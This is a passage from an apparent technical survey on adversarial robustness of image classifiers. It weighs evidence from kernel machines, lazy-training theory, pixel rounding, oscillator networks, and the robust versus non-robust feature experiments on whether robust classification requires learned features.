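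The models also differ on whether more data helps. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, no amount of data makes an accurate classifier robust, whereas in Prach and Lampert's, robust accuracy keeps improving until the learner has seen most of the strings. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. This suggests that the main problem at present is a shortage of data, though accuracy could still reach a ceiling with larger training sets. Prach and Lampert argue that there is no low ceiling, because people classify pictures both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues had already questioned this argument. They saw no concrete evidence that people are such perfect classifiers, and noted that networks outperform people on some vision tasks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore.

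Most of these models also assume, perhaps wrongly for real networks, that adversarial examples exploit features that predict the label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes these examples from "adversarial bugs", which cross the decision boundary without directly using any predictive feature. A theorem about which predictive features a network learns doesn't explain these bugs, and a network could in principle remove them without learning any new features.

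## Comparisons of fixed and learned features

A robust classifier for the concentric spheres does not need learned features, because it can use the length of the input vector. Nobody knows a feature that simple for images, but one can still test whether they require learned features by fixing a large, general-purpose feature map in advance, training only the head, and comparing the result with networks that learn their features.

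### Kernel machines and random features

A kernel K(x, z) measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel is

$$K(x,z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-z\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length scale σ. A kernel machine compares a new input with each of the n training examples and adds up the similarities, using trained weights αᵢ:

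$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,K(x,x_i).$$

With several classes, there is one such sum for each class, and the largest sum decides the label.

This is a linear head on a fixed feature map. For any kernel of this kind there is a map φ, usually with infinitely many features, such that K(x, z) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(z). The sum above is therefore a weighted sum of the features of x, and training sets only the weights. The feature map also depends on the length scale, a single number that usually comes from a search on held-out data.

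We can work out how far the features move without computing them. Each vector φ(x) has length 1, so an ℓ2 perturbation of size r moves it by

$$\|\varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\|=\sqrt{2-2e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}}\ \le\ \frac{r}{\sigma}.$$

This holds for every input, so the Gaussian map has a failure probability of zero at any tolerance above r/σ. With σ = 4, a perturbation of size 0.5 moves the features by at most 0.125, while two very different inputs have feature vectors about 1.41 apart. The map's stability is therefore guaranteed in advance, but it is less clear whether a linear head on it can classify pictures accurately and with large enough margins.

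Random features approximate a kernel by representing each image as a finite list of numbers. Each number is a simple function, such as a cosine, of a randomly weighted sum of the pixel values. With enough features, the inner product of two images' lists is close to the kernel's value for that pair.

### Lazy training

A very wide network can fit its training data while its weights stay close to their random starting values, which is called lazy training. The network's output is then nearly linear in the weights, so the network acts like a linear head on fixed features. These features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, and their inner product is the neural tangent kernel.

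Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, prove that such networks are fragile. Their network has one hidden layer of m neurons,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}a_s\max(0,\,w_s\cdot x),$$

where each aₛ is a random sign that never changes, each weight vector wₛ starts with random normal entries, and the inputs have d values and length 1. The network counts as lazy if no weight vector has moved by more than a constant divided by √m. For any given input, with high probability over the starting weights, a single gradient step with a length of order 1/√d flips the label. This holds for all the lazy networks at once, however their weights were found, so adversarial training can't help if it stays in the lazy regime. For any data distribution on inputs of length 1, the robust error at a radius of roughly this order is at least 90%.

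The proof compares the size of the network's output with the size of its gradient. Before training, the output is a random sum of size around 1, while its gradient has length around √d. Moving the input by 1/√d along the gradient therefore changes the output by about 1, which is enough to change its sign if the constants are right. Lazy training can shift the output by only a constant and barely affects the gradient. Bubeck and others had earlier proved the same vulnerability for networks with random, untrained weights.

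The theorem requires the width to be at least d^2.4 but at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, no width satisfies both conditions until d reaches about 3 million. For MNIST, where d is 784, the width would have to be at least 8.8 million and at most 141. The theorem therefore applies mainly to very high dimensions, and its relevance to real images depends on the experiments.

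Wang and colleagues trained networks of 1,000 to 100,000 neurons to tell zeros from ones in MNIST, with the digits shrunk to various sizes. All had test errors below 1%. As predicted, the smallest perturbation that flipped a label shrank as the number of pixels, d, increased. They then used adversarial training, but pulled the weights back whenever they left the lazy regime. With 1,000 neurons, robust accuracy fell to zero at perturbation radii slightly above 5/√d, which for a full-size digit is 18% of the input's length.

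Robust accuracy rose abruptly when the weights could move further. At a radius of 0.2, networks whose weight vectors could move slightly more than 25/√m withstood every PGD attack, but robust accuracy soon fell to zero under tighter limits. With m = 1,000 neurons, 25/√m is 0.79, less than 3% of a weight vector's initial length of about 28.

This is good evidence that robust classification on this task requires learned features, because the data, architecture and training method were the same and the only difference was whether the features could change. However, the comparison covers only one kind of fixed feature map, and the features needed to change surprisingly little.

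In networks that are not lazy, the tangent kernel changes during training, which gives another way to track the features. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, split the kernel into features and measured each one's accuracy with and without an attack. Training tended to fit the robust features first. But a classifier restricted to the robust features of a standard model wasn't robust, so selecting from the existing features was not enough.

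The kernel changed much faster during adversarial training than during standard training. Its rotation let the network learn new robust features, and robust features gained weight relative to the others. This supports the view that adversarial training makes the learned features more robust, but it doesn't establish that a robust classifier needs this change.

### Kernel machines under attack

The strongest evidence against the view that robust feature maps must be learned comes from *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* by Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026). They compared kernel machines with fully connected networks, a small convolutional network (LeNet) and a much larger one (WideResNet-28-10) on three datasets of small greyscale images. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (an extended version of MNIST). They attacked the models with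 100 steps of PGD and with one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and took the lower of the two accuracies.

The table gives accuracy in per cent at three ℓ∞ radii, where a radius of 0 means unaltered images. None of the models had adversarial training. Both kernel machines use the Laplacian kernel, which depends on the distance between inputs rather than the squared distance.

| Model | Fashion-MNIST: 0 | 8/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST: 0 | 8/255 | 20/255 |
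|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| Kernel machine, squared loss | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| Kernel machine, logistic loss | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |

On Fashion-MNIST, with perturbations of size 8/255, the kernel machine with squared loss has robust accuracy 39 points higher than LeNet's and almost the same ordinary accuracy. Yadav and colleagues report gaps in robust accuracy of up to 40 points on ten-class tasks and up to 70 points on two-class tasks.

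They also say that kernel machines are consistently more robust than standard networks, but their figures don't support this at small radii. On KMNIST at 8/255, the WideResNet is 8 points more robust than the better kernel machine in the table, and it is also more robust on QMNIST. The kernel machines start with lower accuracy but lose it more slowly as the radius grows, so they are more robust only at larger radii.

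Some kernel machines did better than adversarially trained networks. On KMNIST at a radius of 40/255, a Gaussian kernel machine with logistic loss had a robust accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet. This comparison favors the kernel machine, because the LeNet was trained against attacks of only 16/255, and adversarially trained networks can fail quickly beyond their training radius. The exact figures may also be unreliable, since the paper gives both 16.2% and 3.9% for another kernel machine at this radius.

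A fairer comparison is to search for the smallest perturbation that makes each model misclassify each picture. For the median KMNIST picture, the kernel machine withstood a perturbation almost twice as large as the adversarially trained networks did. It also withstood larger perturbations on Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST. However, its accuracy on unperturbed pictures is lower. The Gaussian kernel with logistic loss reaches 87.0% on Fashion-MNIST.

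Yadav and colleagues also trained kernel machines for robustness, by penalising the size of the output's gradient at each training example. The resulting classifier is still a linear function of the same fixed features, so this training changes only the head. On KMNIST, its ordinary accuracy was 88.4% and its robust accuracy at 20/255 was 82.4%. In the picture-by-picture comparison, fooling it took larger perturbations than fooling any other model. Training took about 24 hours, compared with 12 minutes for an adversarially trained LeNet.

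### Checks for masked gradients

These results would mean little if the attacks had failed because of uninformative gradients. Yadav and colleagues therefore also used SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's loss at randomly altered inputs. If SPSA succeeds more often than PGD, the true gradients are probably misleading.

On KMNIST, a classifier with 50,000 random features for the Laplacian kernel had an ordinary accuracy of 89.4%. Its accuracy was 84.6% under PGD at 8/255, but only 30.1% under SPSA. Yadav and colleagues attribute this gap to the very large random weights that the Laplacian kernel sometimes requires.

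The other models passed the check, including the one using random features for the Gaussian kernel. With 50,000 random features, it reached 89.7% ordinary accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 42.9% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 26.9% robust accuracy for LeNet. This is the clearest evidence from images against the view that robust classification requires learned features, because the features are random and only the head is trained.

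However, the check would probably miss moderate masking because SPSA was a weak attack here. It left one Gaussian kernel machine with 77.3% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, whereas PGD left it with 50.7%. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that attacks designed for networks may make kernel machines look more robust than they are, although they think this is unlikely.

The classifiers with Gaussian random features became more robust as the number of features increased. Hassani and Javanmard had proved that too many random features can harm robustness, in a limit where the numbers of inputs, features and examples grow together. Yadav and colleagues question whether that result applies in practice. But the theorem is about adversarial training, and these classifiers were trained in the ordinary way, so the two results don't directly conflict.

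### Fixed features that are not stable

A shorter length scale generally made the Laplacian kernel machines more robust to larger attacks but often reduced their ordinary accuracy. The gain in robustness is surprising because a shorter length scale also makes the feature vector move further under the same perturbation.

This may be because the classifier becomes more like a nearest-neighbour classifier. Suppose the closest training example is at a distance of 8 and another is at 9. With a length scale of 0.5, the Laplacian kernel makes the closer example's similarity about 7 times the other's. With a length scale of 0.05, the ratio is about 500 million, so the closest example practically determines the label. An attack may change all the similarities greatly, but the label stays the same if the same example, or another of its class, remains the closest.

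The KMNIST result at 40/255 also counts against the internal reading. An attacker can shift all 784 pixel values by that amount, for an ℓ2 distance of 4.4. Even at the longest length scale that Yadav and colleagues tried for this model, 4, such a shift moves the feature vector by 0.95, nearly its entire length. Yet the attack failed to change the label on 73.4% of pictures. The features are therefore unstable on every input relative to their size, but most of their movement has little effect on the head's output.

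### Letting a kernel machine learn features

Recursive feature machines add feature learning to a kernel machine. After fitting the machine, the procedure averages products of the output's gradients over the training examples. This measures which directions in pixel space affect the output most. The procedure then rescales the inputs to give those directions more weight in the distance between images, and fits the machine again.

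On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, feature learning raised the ordinary accuracy of one Gaussian kernel machine from 62.6% to 82.5%. Robust accuracy was slightly higher with learned features than with fixed ones at a perturbation radius of 2/255 (56.6% against 53.9%), but lower at 8/255 (21.3% against 34.4%). For the Laplacian kernel, more rounds of feature learning lowered robust accuracy on SVHN and on all three grayscale image datasets.

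Results on tabular data were mixed. In detecting phishing websites, feature learning raised accuracy from 31.1% to 63.5% under the smallest attack and from 92.6% to 95.2% with no attack. On two other datasets, it lowered accuracy under attack.

These machines learn the features that help classify unaltered data. Their loss of robustness is consistent with mathematical models in which standard training favors fragile features, but it doesn't show how features learned through adversarial training would perform.

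The evidence is much thinner for colour photographs. Yadav and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 only on five two-class tasks, such as deer against trucks. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of the five, by up to 4 points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under ℓ2 attacks and more robust under ℓ∞ attacks. Yadav and colleagues deliberately chose simpler datasets, where kernel machines are competitive with networks. However stable a fixed map is, it can't match the best CIFAR-10 networks under attack if it is poor at recognising unaltered photographs.

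### Why the lazy-training theorem allows robust kernel machines

The theorem suggests that fixed features cannot work, but they perform well in the experiments. This difference is largely due to how the theorem and the experiments treat the network's random starting function.

A lazy network's output is its random initial function plus the change made by training. In the proof, the initial function has a gradient of length about √d, and lazy training changes that gradient by much less. The vulnerability therefore comes almost entirely from the random function, which training never removes. Making all the weights larger doesn't help, because it also scales up the random function. A kernel machine's output is zero before training, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

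Removing the random function doesn't guarantee robustness. Tsilivis and Kempe calculated adversarial examples directly from tangent kernels, without training a network, and these examples fooled the corresponding wide networks. Some fixed maps are fragile on real pictures, but others are fairly robust, which is enough to refute the claim that robust classification in general requires learning the feature map. Photographs may still need learned features in practice.

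### Rounding pixels to black or white

A fixed preprocessing step can also make a learned network more robust. Eykholt and colleagues set every pixel value below 0.5 to 0 and every other value to 1 before passing the image to an MNIST network. The table gives accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3.

| MNIST network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.17% | 0% |
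| Standard training with rounding | 98.93% | 74.64% |
| Adversarial training | 98.04% | 89.72% |
| Adversarial training with rounding | 99.29% | 91% |

Rounding also helped beyond the training radius. At a radius of 0.35, the standard network with rounding kept 64.11% accuracy, almost twice that of the adversarially trained network without rounding.

Rounding works because most MNIST pixels are far from the threshold. About 82% are near 0 and 8% are near 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. Rounding erases any change that leaves a pixel on the same side of the threshold, so an attacker with a radius of 0.3 can affect only the pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, which are about 7.5% of the total, or 59 of 784.

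The figure of 74.64% may be too high. A step function has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD has no useful gradient to follow. Eykholt and colleagues describe using BPDA, the substitute-gradient method, against the adversarially trained version. If they attacked the other version without it, they may have missed many adversarial examples.

This is only partial evidence against the view that robust classification requires learning a robust feature map. The rounding step is fixed and provides much of the robustness, but a deep network still has to learn to recognise the digits in the rounded images.

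The nearest-neighbour classifier in Eykholt and colleagues' theorem is an idealised version of rounding that replaces each whole input, instead of each pixel, with the nearest known one. If the known inputs are linearly separable as well as far enough apart, a linear classifier is enough after this replacement. Without the replacement, a linear classifier's boundary might pass too close to some of the inputs. Rounding can be used when the full set of natural inputs is unknown, but it doesn't carry the same guarantee.

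Neither version works well for photographs. Eykholt and colleagues recommend rounding for images with a static background, where the presence of one type of pixel defines the object. Pixel values in a photograph span the whole range. If they were spread evenly, an attacker with a radius of 8/255 could flip about 6% of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and each flip would turn a barely visible change into a jump from black to white.

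Using more levels would preserve more of the picture but also create more thresholds. With eight equal levels, the attacker could change about 44% of the numbers, each by a whole level, which is about four times the original change. Replacing a photograph with its nearest known neighbour can fail for a different reason: a new photograph may not be close to any known photograph of the same class. Prach and Lampert's guarantee for such classifiers needs far more examples than anyone could collect.

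### An oscillating network for CIFAR-10

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 86.81%. If correct, this would beat the best model on RobustBench, at 73.71%, without any adversarial training. The network learns its features, so it isn't a counterexample to the learned reading. It matters for the training reading, because it would show that training can produce a robust classifier without using an attack.

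The network uses oscillators instead of ordinary neurons. Each oscillator is an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction in a plane. At every step, the picture and the neighbouring arrows turn it, and the network learns how strongly they do so. The next layer uses only the arrows' directions relative to one another. If a perturbation disturbs a few arrows, their neighbours may pull them back.

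In the first stage of training, the network learns without labels by predicting its representation of one altered copy of a picture from another copy. In the second, it learns to classify with labels. Habibi and colleagues call the combination oscillatory predictive learning. The oscillators matter most for robustness. A network with them but without the first stage had a robust accuracy of 64.98% and an ordinary accuracy of 84.99%, while a standard ResNet-50 trained with both stages had 0.17% and 82.04%.

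Because the arrows start in random directions, Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack meant for random defences, which runs two forms of PGD, with gradients averaged over 20 draws. They also tried other attacks:

| Attack at 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gradient-free search (Square Attack) | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack for random defences | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps and 5 restarts | 76.10% |
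| Adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

An attacker who knows the network could use the transferred examples in the last row, so a good attack on the network itself should succeed at least as often. AutoAttack's success rate was six points lower, so it must have missed many adversarial examples. Habibi and colleagues argue that the weak result of the gradient-free search is a sign of informative gradients, but the transferred examples are evidence against this. The network's robust accuracy is already at most about 70.6%, below the RobustBench record, and Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may lower the figure further.

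The first training stage may work partly by making the network harder to attack by gradient search. It raised accuracy by 11.65 points under AutoAttack but by only 3.54 points against the transferred examples.

The results are also very sensitive to small changes. When the arrows could point in four dimensions instead of two, ordinary accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that the extra freedom lets a perturbation avoid the pull of the neighbouring arrows. Another possibility is that only the two-dimensional arrows hide useful gradients. Even two runs with the same listed settings had robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%, with ordinary accuracies of 87.91% and 89.61%.

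A version of the network without random starting directions scored 76.81%, with an ordinary accuracy of 85.25%. Researchers could test that version with all four of AutoAttack's standard attacks and an attack designed for oscillators. Without such tests, the network is only weak evidence that training without attacks can find robust features for photographs.

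## Experiments on data stripped of robust or non-robust features

Another way to study what robust classification requires is to change the training data and keep the training method the same. If standard training on images with only robust features produced a robust network, the non-robust features in ordinary data would be the reason standard training usually fails to produce one. These experiments bear mainly on the training reading.

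The best-known experiments on data stripped of robust or non-robust features come from Ilyas and colleagues, who call a feature non-robust if it predicts the label but an attacker can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label. They tried to make one dataset that contains only robust features and another in which only non-robust features predict the label.

### Pictures rebuilt from a robust network's features

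The first dataset starts from a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

1. Take a training picture, say of a truck, and record its features in the robust network.
2. Pick a second training picture at random, whatever its class.
3. Change the second picture by gradient descent, in 1,000 steps, to bring its features as close as possible to those of the truck.
4. Store the result with the label "truck", and repeat for every training picture.

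Gradient descent starts from a random picture so that the features the robust network ignores will be useless for predicting the new label. These features should stay roughly as they were in the starting picture, whose class has nothing to do with that label. Ilyas and colleagues couldn't enforce this because they had no list of the ignored features, so they assumed that gradient descent leaves them alone.

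They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the standard way. The table gives its accuracy on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images, both without an attack and under a PGD attack.

| Training | No attack | ℓ2 radius 0.25 | ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, "robust" dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
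| Standard, "robust" dataset started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Standard, dataset from a non-robust network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the rebuilt images gave much more robustness than standard training on the originals, but much less than adversarial training. At the smaller radius, Ilyas and colleagues attacked the model with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and tried a second loss function, and accuracy under attack on the normal test images levelled off at about 48%. It was 77% on the rebuilt training images and 62% on rebuilt versions of the test images. So about half of the 29-point drop came from poor generalisation, and the other half from the difference between rebuilt and normal images.

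The last row is a control that uses the same steps but takes the features from a standardly trained network. The new network was accurate but had no robustness at a radius of 0.5, so the rebuilding process alone doesn't explain the robustness in the other rows. The pattern also held when the new network had a different architecture from the source.

### Wrong labels that lead to right answers

For the second dataset, Ilyas and colleagues started from a standardly trained ResNet-50.

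1. For each training picture, choose a target class. In one version the target is random, and in the other it is always the next class in the list, so every frog gets the target "horse".
2. Perturb the picture with 100 steps of PGD, within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, to make the network classify it as the target.
3. Store the perturbed picture with the target as its label.

To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled, because the frogs still look like frogs but are labelled "horse". If a new network trained on these pictures relies on robust features, it will learn to call anything that looks like a frog a horse, including a normal frog. But if it relies on the faint patterns that the attack added, and these also occur in real horses, it will classify normal pictures correctly.

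The table gives the new networks' accuracy on normal test images with correct labels. Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal. The attack on this dataset had an ℓ2 radius of 3.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

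With next-class targets on CIFAR-10, the network gave 43.7% of test pictures the correct label and 16.2% the next class's label. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to create the perturbations instead, the newly trained network gave 5.8% the correct label and 65.5% the next class's label. Small perturbations rarely change a robust network's predictions, so the second dataset contained few misleading patterns and the new network learned the shifted labels.

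*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments in 2026 and found accuracies of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with next-class targets. This confirms that standard training can reach useful accuracy from patterns people can't see, even when the visible content points to the wrong answer. If the question is about training, the result explains why a network might need some pressure to prefer robust features. It doesn't show that a robust classifier has to consist of them.

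### Leaked features and copied networks

One objection is that the perturbations may also carry robust features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. If labels are assigned at random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with the label. If the attack always pushes the feature towards the label, the correlation becomes 0.1. A new network trained on these images can learn this weak correlation and then do well on normal images, where the feature separates the classes completely.

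In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much this could contribute. Goh trained a new linear classifier on only the ten linear features of a robust linear classifier, whose robustness at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 can be calculated exactly. Trained on the random-target dataset, the new classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images, where guessing gives 10%. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure. The leak matters considerably more when compared with the 63.3% for CIFAR-10. The 23.5% is also only a lower bound, since a deeper network might find more leakage.

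With next-class targets, Goh's classifier reached only 6.81% accuracy, worse than guessing. The robust features in that dataset are consistently associated with the wrong class, and a small perturbation can't reverse this. Ilyas and colleagues designed the dataset partly for this reason, and Goh agrees that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7% accuracy achieved by training on it.

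Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objects that the new network may simply be copying the old one. Any set of inputs labelled by a model contains information about that model, and a modest number of them is enough to recover a linear classifier. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that the experiment works across architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. They think it copies features, which would help on normal pictures only if those features were useful there.

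### Features or bugs

The title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* suggests that adversarial examples always exploit useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed ones that don't. Besides the network f under attack, the method uses ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀ with the same architecture and different random starting weights. For a picture with true label y and target t, it looks for a perturbed version x′ with a low value of

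$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y).$$

The first term makes the attacked network, f, predict class t, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the correct label. A pattern that indicates class t would affect all eleven networks, so the search has to find a pattern specific to f.

Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both attacks fooled the original network on more than 98% of pictures. The table shows how often the adversarial examples also fooled a freshly trained network, and what a network trained on them predicted for normal test pictures.

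| Attack | Fools a fresh network | Predicts the right class | Predicts the next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples contain almost nothing that helps classify normal images. They also count against the copying objection, because their labels match the original network's predictions as well as the labels of ordinary adversarial examples do.

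Engstrom and colleagues accept the result and say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs. They argue that removing the bugs would not be enough, because the useful non-robust features would remain. They also argue that networks prefer non-robust features to robust ones, citing the 43.7% versus 16.2% result. Nakkiran's PGD results suggest that this preference depends on the attack, because with ℓ∞ perturbations the network followed the visible content more often than the hidden patterns.

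This dispute matters for the training reading, because a network could in principle lose its bugs without learning any new features.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* tries to measure how common each kind is. It trains four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and averages their outputs. It then measures how far the attack shifts this average and divides by the typical difference between natural pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means the other networks also respond as if to a picture of a different class, so the attack probably changed a feature of the data. A score near 0 indicates a bug. As a check, the paper uses Nakkiran's method to make low-scoring examples and applies the small random rotations, crops and colour changes used in training. About 86% return to their original label, while 95% of ordinary PGD examples keep the target label.

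For a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 64% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. For an adversarially trained network, the share was 37% at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255. Attacks that exploit bugs therefore tend to need smaller perturbations than attacks that exploit features, and adversarial training protects against both.

The paper also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the loss under the worst small change to the network's weights, without perturbing the images. This removed many of the bugs. Robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1% for perturbations of 1/255, but was only 7.5% at 3/255. The average perturbation needed to change the data features was about 3.3/255, the same as for standard training, compared with 13/255 for adversarial training.

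These results are fairly good evidence for the training reading. Removing bugs helped only against tiny perturbations, and the method that gave substantial robustness also made features harder to change. However, the score counts any weakness that the networks share as a feature. The networks all learned from the same pictures in the same way, so they could share flaws that don't help classify natural pictures. The paper describes bugs and features as two ends of a spectrum.

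### Non-robust features under other training methods

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a useful feature should help under many training methods. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) from the features of robust and non-robust networks, as in the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. They then trained networks on the rebuilt images without labels, using contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, which fills in missing patches; and diffusion models, which remove noise. They trained a linear head on each network's features and divided the head's accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with the original pictures.

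On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust data gave a ratio of 0.65 with ordinary supervised training, but only 0.14 with a diffusion model and 0.07 with contrastive learning. The robust data gave ratios of 0.88, 0.86 and 0.78, in the same order. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning gave a ratio of 0.43 with non-robust data and 0.79 with robust data.

Likewise, a new network trained on non-robust patterns from a contrastive network reached 60% accuracy when it also used contrastive learning, but 19% when it used supervised learning. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method, not real features of the pictures.

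That conclusion depends on what counts as real. The definition of Ilyas and colleagues requires only a correlation with the label, and patterns that work for only one training method can still meet it. A faint pattern that identifies the class may also be of little use for filling in missing patches, so a method trained to do that may not retain it. The important point for robust classification is that supervised classifiers learn these patterns, which the new results don't contradict. The results make it more plausible that the training objective, as well as the data, determines which fragile features a network learns.

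### The "robust" dataset under stronger attacks

The results on the dataset stripped of non-robust features matter most for robust classification, because if standard training on robust features reliably gave a robust network, supplying the right features would be enough. Two groups tested this with AutoAttack, which didn't exist when Ilyas and colleagues published their results.

In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) rebuilt CIFAR-10 from the features of a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks. They used standard training to fit four networks to the rebuilt images, then attacked the networks at a radius of 8/255.

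| Network | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% |
| AlexNet | 51.62% | 25.64% | 0.02% |
| VGG11 | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% |
| ResNet-20 | 66.29% | 7.35% | 0.00% |

The apparent robustness came from gradient masking. The networks became almost completely certain about nearly every test image. On images they classified correctly, the loss and its gradient shrank towards zero, so PGD had little gradient to follow. On images they misclassified, the loss kept growing. With adversarial training, the loss fell on both groups.

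Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same failure with a more direct method, which adjusts the training images until a kernel machine fitted to them withstands PGD. A small convolutional network trained on the adjusted CIFAR-10 images was 67.0% accurate under PGD, more than twice as accurate as an adversarially trained network of the same design. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 0.0%, compared with 26.2% for the adversarially trained network.

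Li and colleagues found a less complete collapse. They point out that Tsilivis and colleagues trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping and shifting the training pictures. Augmentation makes a big difference to robustness here:

| Augmentation | No attack | AutoAttack, ℓ2 0.5 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
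| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

Accuracy under AutoAttack is about 20% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. This is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported under PGD, so their result was not just an artefact of weak attacks. But it is far below the 70.9% accuracy of the adversarially trained network that supplied the features.

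Training methods other than supervised learning did worse. Li and colleagues trained encoders (the part of a network before the head) on a "robust" dataset and added a linear head. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 4/255, accuracy was 0.2% with contrastive learning and 3.5% with supervised training. They conclude that robust features in the data are not enough to make a classifier robust, and that some of the vulnerability comes from the model and its training.

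This result is about whether robust features are sufficient for robust classification, while the question here is whether they are necessary. It still matters because the "robust" dataset was the best-known experimental support for the idea that learning robust features is most of what a classifier needs to be robust. If a network can learn from such data and remain fragile, then adversarial training must do more than select which features in the data predict the label.

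### Did these networks learn robust features at all?

The failure may have occurred because the networks learned robust features but were fragile for some other reason, or because they never learned robust features from the "robust" data.

Nakkiran gives an example of a network that becomes fragile even though its training data can be classified robustly. The pictures are all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as 1, a linear classifier can tell the two apart under any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 such pictures was still robust after one pass through the data. By the time it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test picture, because it had bent its decision boundary around the mislabelled training pictures. Engstrom and colleagues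 note that without label noise or overfitting, standard networks are not vulnerable on this task.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* favours the second explanation for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images. Under targeted PGD, its network trained on these images had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at an ℓ∞ radius of 3/255, 9.3% at 5/255 and 2.0% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network had 61.6% at 8/255. If bugs caused this gap, most of the successful attacks should have scored near zero. Only 9.6% of those at 8/255 scored below 0.1, so the attacks mostly changed features that other networks trained on the same data also used.

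The paper then rebuilt the pictures a second time, using the features of the network trained on the "robust" dataset. These pictures mostly looked like their random starting pictures, as they do when the source is a standard network, whereas those from the first round had looked like the class on their label. The network had apparently still learned non-robust features. The paper suggests that robust features are partly made up of useful non-robust ones, and that standard training can learn those parts without learning the whole robust feature.

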